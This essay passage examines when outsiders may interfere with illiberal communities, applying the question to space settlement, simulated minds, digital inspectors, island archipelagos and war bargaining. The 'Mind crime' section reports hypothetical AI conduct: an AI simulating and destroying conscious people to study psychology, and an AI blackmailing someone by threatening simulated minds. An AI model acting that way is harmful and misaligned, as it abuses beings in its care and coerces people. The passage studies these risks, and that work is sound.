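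Settlers might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere, on what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik doubts that this would make up for the harm, because nobody has found any aliens to rescue, any that exist may not be sentient, and people might not want to spend the energy.

He also considers whether humans should settle space first to keep out someone worse. Suppose that human settlement would cause half a unit of suffering and alien settlement a whole unit. Then it's better for humans to go if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. But human values might not stay in control. If there is a 50% chance that something as bad as the aliens takes over the human project, its expected harm rises to 0.75 units, so the chance of aliens has to be above 75%. He made up these numbers for illustration, but anyone who wants to expand to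 forestall a cruel rival faces the same risk that their own successors could turn out as bad.

The number of victims could be enormous. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) defines a suffering risk as the risk of severe suffering vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. It cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in hellish conditions, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

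Sotala and Gloor also report a more hopeful argument, that people are "not evil, just lazy". Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because it is cheap, and they may stop when something else is cheaper. Nobody has evidence to settle how often this would happen across a galaxy, and Tomasik's 70% is a personal judgment. These fears justify conditions on settlement much better than a ban. A rule that nobody could leave until everyone else approved of their values would trap people fleeing from the elders along with the elders. Tomasik himself would rather offer settlers his cooperation in exchange for safeguards.

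### The power of an operator

Suppose instead that the valley is nearby, simulated on a computer in someone's basement, and that its inhabitants are conscious. In a real valley, a girl might get a letter past the elders while they sleep. But the computer's owner can read the letter as she writes it, erase her memory of writing it, make a thousand copies of her, or run her worst day again.

He is also responsible for her in a way that a neighbouring country isn't. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that creators must consider the welfare of any AI with moral status. They count both the original developer and whoever starts a particular copy as creators, so the man in the basement can't excuse himself by saying he only downloaded the program. The computer is within his boundary, but the people on it don't belong to him, just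 as children don't belong to their parents.

The operator also can't claim to be tolerating the valley by leaving it alone, since it exists only as long as he keeps it running. Even if the simulated elders invented forced marriage without any prompting from him, he could stop it with little effort and no risk of war. Walzer's concern for self-government still matters here, because the inhabitants would have no politics of their own if the operator corrected every bad decision. That is a reason to let them make ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't justify letting them torture someone when he could prevent it by typing a command.

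The inhabitants' contentment is also weaker evidence than it would be outside a simulation. Real elders need years to teach a girl to accept her marriage, but an operator can edit a simulated girl's preferences directly. Bostrom and Shulman think designing an AI's motives is not wrong in general. They say we should make minds that would approve of having been created, but should avoid making miserable ones even if they would approve, because a designer could engineer that approval.

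Mill's conditions about freedom to leave and appeals for help mean little in a simulation. A girl inside one might not know that there is an outside, and any appeal she made would go through the operator's machine. To leave, she would need someone to copy her to another computer and provide a world for her to live in. Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind could survive such a transfer, so leaving may be technically easy, but she would still need the operator's permission or outsiders who could override him.

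### Mind crime

The operator of a simulation could also be an AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. For example, an AI that wanted to understand human psychology might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through various situations, and then destroy them. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI could threaten to mistreat simulated minds to blackmail someone who cared about them.

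People normally have a right to think what they like, however nasty, partly because a cruel daydream doesn't hurt the person in it. That reason no longer holds if the daydream contains someone who can feel. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think regulators may need to monitor and restrict even an AI's private thoughts. They would still let a digital actor play a grieving widow, as a human actor may, provided the performance doesn't create an inner character who really grieves.

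Businesses could also profit from cruelty. Sotala and Gloor imagine online games whose computer-controlled characters are sentient. Players of existing games kill thousands of characters, so even a fairly small number of players could have a very large number of victims if the characters were sentient. Bostrom and Shulman would forbid creating suffering minds for entertainment. They would accept characters that only imitate suffering, if such characters are possible, and players might not notice the difference.

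### Counting minds that may not be there

All this assumes that the simulated girls are moral patients. Bostrom and Shulman believe that a computer could be conscious if it carried out the right kind of computation, and that a detailed enough simulation of a human brain would be. They reject the philosopher John Searle's view that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. They also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This principle would forbid discrimination against a conscious simulation, but it provides no way to determine whether a given simulation is conscious.

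One way to act under this doubt is to count expected subject-years. A subject-year is a year of life as a moral patient experiences it. Let *N* be the number of minds, *s* their speed relative to a human brain, and *p* the probability that they are moral patients. The expected number of subject-years in each calendar year is

*E* = *N* × *s* × *p*.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being someone gains from a longer life, and the same reasoning applies to suffering. For 1,000 minds running at 100 times normal speed, with a 10% chance of being moral patients, *E* is 1,000 × 100 × 0.10 = 10,000. The table changes one input at a time.

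| Change to the example | Expected subject-years per calendar year |
|---|---|
| No change | 10,000 |
| Normal speed instead of 100 times faster | 100 |
| 1% chance of being moral patients | 1,000 |
| 65% chance of being moral patients | 65,000 |
| A million minds | 10,000,000 |
| All 1,000 are identical, and identical copies count once | 10 |
| The program runs for only one day | About 27 |

The row about copies depends on a philosophical dispute. Bostrom and Shulman think running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. Someone who thinks the second run adds no experience would divide the total by a thousand if all the minds were identical.

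The total also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If the minds all have the same design, probably either all or none of them are moral patients. So there is a 90% chance that none are and a 10% chance that the computer produces 100,000 subject-years every year. That is different from knowing that 100 of the 1,000 minds are moral patients. *E* also measures only how much life there is. To estimate suffering, one would have to multiply *E* by the share of time the minds spend suffering and by the severity of that suffering.

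Many people would not count this way. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers, who were asked how confident they would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the adults and 65% among the researchers. If people applied these thresholds strictly, they would give the 1,000 minds no moral consideration at 10% confidence.

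A threshold that high is hard to defend when the stakes are large. A demolition crew that thought there was a 10% chance of people in a building would check before blowing it up. But with no threshold at all, anyone could demand attention by claiming that a program had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a trillion people. The earlier test for raiding the valley suggests a middle course. At 10%, interfering makes sense only if the good it would do if there are victims is more than nine times the harm it would do if there are none. Pausing a program to examine it could easily pass this test, but storming a hospital's data centre might not.

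### Whether switching it off is a rescue

Suppose outsiders become convinced that the basement valley has victims. Shutting down the simulation, the most obvious way to intervene, might kill everyone they want to save.

In *Surface Detail* (2010), a novel by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, some civilisations copy the minds of the dead into virtual Hells, where they are tortured. Defenders of the Hells say that people behave better when they fear damnation. The two sides agree to settle the dispute with a simulated war and abide by the result, but when the opponents of the Hells are losing, they cheat and then try to destroy the real computers that run the Hells. In one Hell, the ruler lets a prisoner grant a final death to one inmate a day, because a little hope makes the others suffer more. Destroying the computer would be a kind of rescue for inmates who long for that death.

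Sotala and Gloor accept that some fates are worse than death, and mention that several countries allow voluntary euthanasia and that some patients choose it. But those patients choose for themselves. Most people in the simulated valley have friends and ordinary pleasures, and even the girls who hate their marriages may want to live. Deleting the valley to free them would be like bombing a real valley to stop its elders. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a deleted mind could be psychologically mature and capable of a very long life, and so could lose a great deal by dying young.

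Outsiders usually have a better option with software because they can pause it and save its state. Bostrom and Shulman compare a brain simulation that resumes later to a person who recovers from a coma. Pausing stops the suffering at once and keeps every other option open. It also lets the rescuers debate what to do without anyone inside noticing the delay. If the valley kept running at 100 times normal speed during a week of debate, its inhabitants would live through nearly two more years.

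Pausing a simulation rescues its inhabitants only if someone eventually restarts the program, or at least wakes them to ask what they want. A thousand years in a forgotten archive would be hard to distinguish from death. A thief who took the saved copy could start the abuse again. Restarting the valley requires hardware, electricity and a decision about what to change. The rescuers could remove the elders' power to beat people without editing anyone's beliefs, tell the inhabitants about the outside world, and offer to move those who wanted to leave. But whoever does this has the same total power over the inhabitants as the previous operator.

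Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the states of today's most advanced AI systems when their developers stop running them, so that someone could revive them later and give them better lives. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the cost of running the systems on storage may be reasonable. Saving the states guards against killing someone by shutting a system down, but it does nothing about any harm the system suffered while running.

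### Inspecting private computers

A ban on abusing simulated minds does little if nobody can detect violations. Neighbours may hear screams from a house, but they would hear nothing unusual from a computer on which simulated people were being tortured. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold such minds, including privately owned machines. They compare this to the services that protect children from abuse at home.

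The comparison is a good one, but inspecting a computer can reveal much more than visiting a family. The computer might contain the owner's letters, medical records and unpublished work. Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital inspector with full access, which would report only whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memory of everything else. The inspector's source code could be public, so owners could check that it had no other function.

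Such an inspector would solve much of the privacy problem if it worked, but it would have to recognise suffering in unfamiliar code, and people disagree about what to look for. Abusers could also test their programs against the inspector's public code and revise them until they passed. Some forms of encryption let a computer process data without revealing it to anyone who examines the machine, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. If the inspector has to be intelligent enough to understand other minds, it may also be a moral patient, and erasing it after each visit would then raise the problem of shutdown again.

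False alarms could be common too. Suppose 100 computers in a million contain abused minds, and an inspector catches 99% of these but wrongly reports 1% of the rest. The inspector would find 99 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one report in a hundred would be right. A report should therefore lead to a pause and a second check before any raid.

| Design | Cost to privacy | Main weakness |
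|---|---|---|
| Search only with a warrant | Low for most people | The victims can't call for help, so suspicion may never arise |
| License only very large computers | Low for ordinary owners | Misses small or efficient simulations |
| Automatic check that reports only violations | Moderate, if the check is honest | Depends on an accurate definition and a trustworthy inspector |
| Continuous central monitoring | Very high | Gives the monitor power over everyone |

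As long as simulating a mind takes a very large computer, licensing and warrants would probably be enough. If ordinary owners could run thousands of minds at home, only the last two designs would find most abuse, and the automatic check would be much less dangerous than central monitoring. The check would still give great power to whoever could change the definition of a violation. Bostrom and Shulman note that governments may also want minimum wage laws, gambling laws and drug prohibitions to apply inside computers. A government could update the check to enforce those laws, and could make it search for dissidents in the same way. Bostrom and Shulman want several parties to share control of automated security forces, and shared control would make sense for changes to the check too.

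### Public opinion on sentient AI

Surveys have mostly asked about AI rather than simulated villages, but the answers bear on whether voters would support such laws. In 2021, 58% of American adults in the AIMS survey, run by a research organisation called the Sentience Institute, supported "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support was 62% in 2023 and 66% in November and December 2024, when the nationally representative sample had 1,099 people. These percentages exclude respondents who had no opinion. Among 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, support was 57%. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave in 2025.

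In a May 2024 survey, Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a ban. They asked about AI systems with "subjective experience", defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban such systems and 41% disagreed, so about 43% of those who took a side favoured a ban. The two surveys used different wording and sampling, so it is unclear why their results differ so much, and neither seems to firmly establish what the public thinks.

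People may also want a ban for reasons other than protecting AI. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) suggests that attention to AI's risks may reduce concern for AI's own interests, although the decline it found in support for protecting sentient AI was not statistically significant.

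Support for protection is weaker and depends on the kind of protection. Respondents to the survey by Dreksler and colleagues tended to agree that an AI with subjective experience should have respect and some legal protection. They were least willing to give it autonomy or civil rights such as voting, and they were divided on whether to protect its welfare for its own sake. They supported protecting animals much more strongly than protecting AI. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* reports that laypeople mostly don't favour legal protection for AI, and that they don't base legal status on the mere capacity to feel pleasure and pain. So a voter could accept that the girls in the basement were suffering and still not want the law to protect them.

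If people obeyed a ban on creating sentient minds, no one would have to decide whether to switch such minds off. But to catch people who broke the ban, the government would have to inspect the same private computers.

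## Separate communities under shared rules

A society could try to keep different ways of life apart instead of deciding which ones to stop. Each value system would get its own territory, and a few common laws would stop the territories from attacking one another. The valley's elders could run their own affairs, and anyone who hated living under them could move. The best-known versions come from the political philosophers Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas, and from Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger.

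### Three versions of the proposal

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, lists about three dozen people, including Moses, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and Yogi Berra, and finds it incredible that one kind of society could be best for all of them. He proposes a "framework for utopia" in which people start whatever communities they like and nobody can force anyone else to join. Communities within this libertarian framework needn't be libertarian themselves. For example, one might ban certain books, and a kibbutz might require members to hand over their earnings or leave.

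Nozick's argument doesn't assume that all ways of life are equally good. Even if one kind of society were best for everyone, he thinks nobody could work out its details in advance. He would rather find it with a filter, in which people try many communities, abandon the bad ones and improve the rest. The filter works only if people know what other communities exist and can move to them.

Kukathas (2003), in *The Liberal Archipelago*, describes a free society as a set of overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that in this metaphor the liberal society is the sea and the associations are islands, which don't have to be liberal. Kukathas would give minority groups no special rights or subsidies, but he would let them run themselves illiberally. His example is a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows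 little of the world beyond his village and can hardly evaluate his beliefs. The fisherman has his family, friends, religion and pride in his skill. Kukathas suggests that it may be more in his interest to be shielded from challenges to his beliefs than to face them.

Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) is a thought experiment in which a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. The colonies later form a united government, UniGov. Alexander wants to avoid a problem with the principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If only violence and theft count as harm, the principle ignores real damage from things like tobacco advertising. If indirect damage counts too, everyone has an excuse to ban everyone else's way of life. On the islands, people who object to tobacco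 advertisements can live where there aren't any, without first winning the argument over whether to ban them.

In a later paper, *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009), Kukathas describes his preferred arrangement as a federation whose members agree only not to attack one another. The three versions differ most in how much the common authority does.

| Version | Who may found a community | What the common rules forbid | Who pays |
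|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Anyone, on any terms compatible with the framework | Invading or seizing other communities; stopping members from leaving | Clients of protective agencies; no forced transfers between communities |
| Kukathas | Any group, including one that rejects liberty | Force against other communities; forcing runaways to return | He sets out no common tax |
| Alexander | Any group large enough to support itself | War, pollution of other islands, unwanted broadcasts, mistreating children, stopping members from leaving | Every community contributes to an army; UniGov also collects taxes |

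All three rely on exit, but they mean different things by it. An exit right is a member's enforceable freedom to leave a community. Alexander's government will fetch a girl who wants to leave. In Kukathas's federation, outsiders may shelter her if she escapes, but may not go in and get her unless she has managed to appoint them as her agents. They also have no right to enter and ask whether she wants to leave.

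### The valley as an island

Suppose the valley's elders take one of the wizard's ships. At first, everyone aboard is an adult who has agreed to a charter giving the elders the final say on work, worship and marriage. UniGov has no reason to refuse them, since Alexander allows a charter to set up even an absolute monarchy.

The elders may expand their community by inviting anyone who accepts the charter, and they may turn away anyone who doesn't. UniGov lets each community decide how much contact it has with the others, so the elders may not broadcast sermons to islands that don't want them. The same rule lets the elders keep out foreign books and television. They could also keep out missionaries, whereas Mill would have let missionaries argue with the Mormons in Utah.

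The settlers will have daughters who never agreed to the arrangement. Alexander calls children UniGov's most important task. He would have it enforce "pretty strict laws on child-rearing" and teach every child a class about the other communities, with directions to the nearest UniGov office. He doesn't say what the laws would forbid. If they required schooling until sixteen and banned marriage before eighteen, the elders would lose the customs they left to preserve, but if they banned only serious injury, a girl could still leave school at twelve and marry at fourteen. So the original dispute about the valley becomes a dispute about what UniGov's laws should contain.

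At fifteen, one of the girls walks to the UniGov embassy and asks to leave. She gets a free ticket and flies out the next day. If anyone holds her back or threatens her family, Alexander says, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". He is exaggerating, but punishing the whole island would also hurt the girls still there. It would be better to arrest the people responsible.

The elders could keep most girls without threatening anyone, by telling them that the UniGov teacher is a liar and that girls who leave end up alone. Alexander admits that his solution for children isn't perfect. He also worries about people who get an expensive education on a high-tax island and then move away to avoid the taxes, and he suggests charging them a higher rate afterwards. Nozick raises the same problem, asking what a leaver owes for an education the community paid for and what he may take with him.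 Any such debt gives the community a way to keep people from leaving, because the elders could put a very high price on a girl's upbringing.

Physical harm to neighbours is easy to deal with. If the island's smoke drifts over the water, UniGov orders the elders to stop and sends the army if they refuse. But suppose the next island complains that boys raised by the elders harass women whenever they come to trade. UniGov must then decide whether an upbringing can count as harm, which is the kind of argument Alexander designed the islands to avoid.

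If the elders attack another island, UniGov's army defeats them, provided it is stronger and follows orders. Clever elders would instead encourage their sons to join UniGov's army and become officers.

### Children and the price of leaving

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that the right to leave a group helps women and girls least, although they often need it most. A traditional group may give girls less schooling than boys, marry them early and teach them that a good woman obeys. By the time a girl could legally leave, she may have two children and no way to earn a living. Members who can't credibly threaten to leave also have less influence over how the group treats them. Okin also thought leaving was an unfair remedy, because a girl may love her family and her religion and should not have to give them up to be treated as an equal.

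In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry, an egalitarian philosopher and fierce critic of multiculturalism, distinguished three kinds of loss that people may face when they leave a group. Some losses are unavoidable, since someone who leaves a church can't go on receiving its sacraments. Others come from people using their own freedom, as when former friends stop calling. A group may also impose losses that it has no right to impose, and Barry thought the state should prevent those. His distinction matters for communities that hold everything in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that some Hutterites whose colony had expelled them could claim no share of its property, although they had worked there for years, so members in that position can leave but will have almost nothing when they do.

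Social pressure can close off exit even when nobody breaks a rule. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a white association whose members shun an unwanted family, along with any white person who refuses to join in. Each member is only choosing whom to associate with, but together they can create something like apartheid over a large area. Barry's distinction between costs doesn't easily deal with this case, because each act seems to be within the member's rights.

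Kukathas replies to such critics that people can be free to leave a community even when leaving is very hard. It may be painful to go because the community gives them so much. He also points to what states have done when they intervened. In the twentieth century, for example, Australian governments took many Aboriginal children from their families, supposedly for the children's own good.

Kukathas's reply about costs is persuasive in the case of an adult who knew what she was joining and now regrets it, but much less so for a girl who has never heard of anywhere else. He concedes that some people in his federation would not want freedom because nobody had shown them it was desirable, and that others would be held by force. But he argues that his critics' standard is hard to apply consistently. Nearly all parents restrict their children without asking them, and try to shape what they will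 want as adults. Communities also disagree about when childhood ends. If every restriction needed the consent of the person restricted, hardly any community could bring up children in its own way.

Norton takes a position between them, and I find no good reason in Kukathas's reply to reject it. He would tolerate illiberal associations but require that everyone be educated and have some other means of support available. He would also intervene when parents refuse medical care for a child. If parents fail to meet minimal standards, "the state ought to be able to exit the child". He says the record of failed interventions is a reason for caution but doesn't show that intervention is never justified. His position would leave the fisherman alone and still keep the elders' daughters in school.

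### How few people move

Even where people are free to leave, most stay. Alexander raises this objection to his own proposal. Americans can move to another state by renting a van, and the states differ a lot on taxes, crime and schools, but few people move for political reasons. They have jobs, houses, friends and parents where they are. The states also don't seem to have changed their policies to attract people. Alexander concludes that the archipelago is useful as a pure case for comparison but isn't a practical plan.

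He returned to the question in *Should Strong Gods Bet On GDP?*, a 2025 post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. He estimated that probably fewer than 10% of Americans belong to a close community with strong values of its own, even on a broad definition. He scored groups out of ten by how fully they had built such a community. The Amish got 10, ultra-Orthodox Jews and Mormons got 9, and the Free State Project, which recruited about 20,000 libertarians to move to New Hampshire, got 7.

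The 10% figure is a guess, and some readers thought it too low. One belonged to a foam-sword fighting club whose members went to one another's weddings, and he suspected that many hobbies have communities like his that outsiders don't notice. In a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that there could be a thousand groups of 50,000 people each, with 50% overlap, without reaching 10%. If the overlap leaves 25 million different people, that is about 7% of Americans. The disagreement is partly about whether a sword-fighting club should count.

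Alexander thinks more people don't form their own communities because they lack the money. Most have to live near a job, and building a town is expensive. He hopes more would do it if they were richer, perhaps because advanced AI had made it possible to pay everyone an income. Several readers doubted this, because the United States is already very rich and its communities are weak. One thought most people want the benefits of a close community without its demands.

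The same reader observed that the Amish and Hasidic Jews keep their communities together by making it very hard to leave. Alexander largely agreed. He distinguished communities that rely on barriers to exit from those that gather people who already like the same things, and he expects only the second kind to do better as people get richer. This is awkward for the archipelago because the communities that most need an exit right are also the ones that easy exit would weaken most, so their leaders have a strong reason to resist it.

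A critic of the 2014 essay predicted that free exit would gradually shrink communities to one or two members each, because anyone facing punishment would found a new island. He also thought people would stay on oppressive islands that produced goods they needed. The evidence from the United States fits the second prediction better than the first. Exit seems more useful for escaping desperate situations than for making every community compete for members, so Nozick's filter would work slowly.

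### Outsiders who still object

Separation satisfies people who mainly want to live by their own values. Nozick calls them existential utopians and expects them to support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionary utopians want everyone to live in one kind of community but will only use persuasion, so they can support it too. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force everyone into one kind of community and will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them.

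The last group has what Carlsmith calls meddling preferences, which moving the elders to an island does nothing to satisfy. Distance may even make matters worse if outsiders rely more on imagination than on what they see. Alexander's follow-up mentions EPIC City, a Muslim community proposed in Texas. Conservative opponents accused its organisers of wanting to impose sharia law, and the organisers answered that they were only planning a neighbourhood around a mosque.

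But some outsiders who object aren't imperialists and only want to stop the elders from beating runaways. Alexander hopes that the islanders will be patriotic about the archipelago and will treat one another much as rival political parties do. It is easier to imagine atheists and monks treating each other this way than to imagine either group treating the elders this way. Citizens may not feel patriotic about the archipelago if they believe that the taxes they pay to UniGov protect child abuse.

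### The common enforcer

Kukathas thinks anyone who values liberty has to choose between two bad arrangements. In the Federation of Liberty, no community may use force against another except in self-defence, so some communities might deny their members all freedom, and even slavery could be lawful. In the Union of Liberty, every community must respect its members' liberty unless they have agreed to give it up. A court with final authority then has to decide what liberty requires, which communities have violated it and who may intervene. Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to take control of that court.

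He chooses the federation because he thinks establishing a supreme power is more dangerous than leaving some abuses alone. He points out that the American constitution accommodated slavery, and that the most notable defender of the Union, evidently Abraham Lincoln, put preserving it above ending slavery. But the example also counts against him, because a federation that never intervened would have let states keep slavery. The Union abolished it in 1865, after defeating states that had left largely to protect it.

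Lester, in *A Critical Commentary on Kukathas's "Two Constructions of Libertarianism"*, rejects the choice, arguing that the federation is not libertarian and that protecting liberty does not require a single legal system. If he is right, several agencies could enforce the same rights with none of them supreme. They would still need some way to settle disagreements about whether the elders had broken the law.

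A simple model shows why a strong enforcer is worth capturing. Suppose there are *n* communities of equal strength, and each gives a share *t* of its strength to a common army. The army's strength is *nt*. If *k* communities rebel together, they have *k*(1 − *t*) left to fight with. The army wins if

*nt* > *k*(1 − *t*), or equivalently *t* > *k*/(*n* + *k*).

With 100 equally strong communities, the army needs about 1% of everyone's combined strength to defeat one rebel, just over 23% to defeat thirty, and more than half to defeat any possible coalition. But anyone who captures the army can defeat just as many communities with it. Two or three communities could stop a captured army that had 1% of the total strength, but nobody could stop one that had more than half. Real military strength doesn't add up so neatly, and soldiers may refuse to fire on their own communities, but the trade-off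 doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Alexander says little about who would run UniGov. The critic of his essay asked who would volunteer for its army, who would write the curriculum for its classes, and why people would love paying taxes to a government in which they have no say. Others defended the essay as a way to judge whether a change moves society towards more or less separation, not as a constitution. This is a fair defence of the thought experiment, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build the islands. Nozick also leaves the question aside, saying he has nothing special to add to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

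That literature suggests that communities could rotate command of the army, keep some defences of their own and require a large majority before the army acts. Each precaution also makes the army slower to help the girl at the embassy, because the elders' allies can use the same votes to delay a rescue.

### A singleton that permits variety

If UniGov can defeat every possible coalition, it is a singleton, however many ways of life it allows. The islands might be as varied as Nozick hoped, with monks on one and nudists on another, but that variety would be safe only as long as the people in charge of UniGov kept wanting it.

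Some people who accept this description still favour such a world, because they fear weapons that would let one small community destroy all the others. If attack is much easier than defence, independent communities can't safely leave one another alone, and the common authority has to watch everyone closely. It would also have to search private computers if people could keep simulated victims on them. If defence is easier, a much weaker authority might be enough. Another suggestion is to give every community advanced AI that will build whatever its owners want but won't harm outsiders. No army would then have to patrol the communities, but whoever controlled the definition of harm would have much the same power as UniGov's generals.

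A singleton could also go wrong everywhere at once. Separate countries can learn from one another's mistakes, and people can flee a bad one for a better one. Under UniGov, people can flee the elders but not UniGov itself. Nozick suggests trying slightly different frameworks in different parts of a country so that each part can learn from the others, though he still expects some common framework to cover them all.

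How little the common law demands depends on whether an island is allowed to leave the archipelago. If islands can leave, the elders can secede as soon as UniGov opens an embassy, and the girls lose their means of leaving. Otherwise, UniGov must be ready to go to war to stop the elders from seceding.

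## Bargaining between groups with opposed values

If the elders' island secedes and UniGov sends its army, people will die on both sides, and somebody will still have to govern the island afterwards on some terms. Both sides would do better to agree on those terms now, without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the American political scientist James Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is why the two sides don't find a settlement they both prefer to fighting, which always brings losses.

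### Deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose A and B dispute a territory, and let *x* be the share that A controls, from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing. Fighting also causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, in the same units as the territory. A can then expect *p* − *a* from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*.

Under a settlement, A gets *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. A prefers this to war if *x* > *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as *x* < *p* + *b*. So both sides prefer any settlement in the range

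*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

If A has a 60% chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, both prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so there is some room for a deal whenever fighting causes any loss. In Fearon's version with money, two people can split $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

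The result holds only if the parties can divide what they are fighting over, do not like gambling for its own sake, and have roughly compatible estimates of who would win. If A thinks it has a 60% chance and B thinks its own chance is 70%, A will insist on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.6, which adds up to more than the whole. Fearon thinks rational leaders should be able to correct such mistakes by comparing what they know, but each side has a reason to bluff about its strength and its willingness to fight, so neither can simply believe the other. His other main explanation for war is that one side may expect to gain later by breaking the deal, which is most dangerous when power is about to shift.

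### When one side abhors what the other does

In Fearon's model, A cares only about the territory that A controls. A group with meddling preferences also cares about what happens in the rest. As an illustration that goes beyond Fearon's article, suppose A loses *m* for every unit that B controls, because B will use it for something A abhors. A settlement is now worth *x* − *m*(1 − *x*) to A, and war is worth *p* − *m*(1 − *p*) − *a*. A prefers the settlement if

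*x* > *p* − *a*/(1 + *m*).

With the same numbers as before and *m* = 4, A's minimum rises from 0.5 to 0.58. B's maximum is still 0.7, so the range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12. A is more willing to fight because victory would now also end the abhorrent practice, while the war would do A no more harm than before. But even if *m* were 99, A's minimum would be only 0.599. However much A hates what B does, it would rather have 60% of the territory for certain than fight a harmful war for a 60% chance of everything.

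If B abhors A's way of life just as much, B's maximum falls too, to *p* + *b*/(1 + *m*). With *m* = 4 on both sides, both would accept only a deal between 0.58 and 0.62, which leaves hardly any room for error. If A mistakenly thought its chance of winning was 65%, it would demand at least 0.63, which is more than B would concede, and B would fight. Without the mutual abhorrence, the same mistake would have been harmless, because A would have accepted anything above 0.55 and B would have conceded up to 0.7. In this model, opposed values don't cause war by themselves, but they make ordinary misjudgments about strength much more dangerous.

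They also give people another thing to bluff about. If B believes that A is horrified, B has to offer at least 0.58 instead of 0.5, so A gains by exaggerating its horror. B therefore has reason to discount what A says, and if A really is horrified, it may have trouble convincing B without giving something up.

### When any surviving practice counts as failure

So far, A has valued each additional piece of territory. Suppose instead that an outcome is worth 1 to A if the abhorrent practice ends everywhere, and 0 if B continues it in even one village. Then every division of the territory is worth 0 to A, while war is worth *p* − *a*, or 0.5. B won't surrender everything, because it can expect 0.3 from fighting. No division satisfies both sides, so A may go to war. It would do so even with a poor chance of winning. If war lowers A's payoff by 0.1, an 11% chance of victory is enough.

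An A with all-or-nothing values would turn down 90% of the territory for a coin toss between everything and nothing. Fearon's assumption about gambling rules this out. He compares leaders who like such gambles to compulsive gamblers and thinks there have been few of them, possibly including Hitler. He may be right about leaders who mainly want to keep their land and power. But someone with all-or-nothing values can choose the coin toss without enjoying risk, because 90% of the territory is worth nothing to her.

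Fearon also doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature. States can pay each other, as the United States paid for Louisiana and Alaska, or link one dispute to another. If an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war. A lottery would in principle work even for an absolutist. If A and B drew lots with a 60% chance for A, A could expect 0.6 and B 0.4, instead of the 0.5 and 0.3 they could expect from war, because neither would suffer the losses of fighting.

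But the loser of the lottery would still have its army, and would have to give up everything it cares about because of a random draw. The civilisations in *Surface Detail* that fought a simulated war over the virtual Hells had this problem when the losing side cheated. Taking turns is no more promising. The elders and the country could agree that girls may be married off at fourteen in even-numbered years, but it is hard to imagine anyone defending this in public.

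Fearon thinks that this kind of public reaction is usually the real obstacle. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could have alternated, but that would have violated so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home. He therefore blames domestic politics rather than the issue itself. This distinction is less helpful when the dispute is about values. If citizens would throw out any government that signed such a deal over the girls, they may simply be acting on their values.

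Still, people who call a practice absolutely intolerable often mean something weaker. Britain wanted to end the whole Atlantic slave trade, but for decades bargained with slave-trading countries and accepted partial bans. It acted as if *m* were large, not as if a single surviving slave ship made all its other successes worthless.

### Paying a group to give up a practice

B may also be able to keep all its territory and give up only the practice. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord considers exchanges of this kind and defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views".

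In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he wouldn't find it very hard to stop eating meat. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

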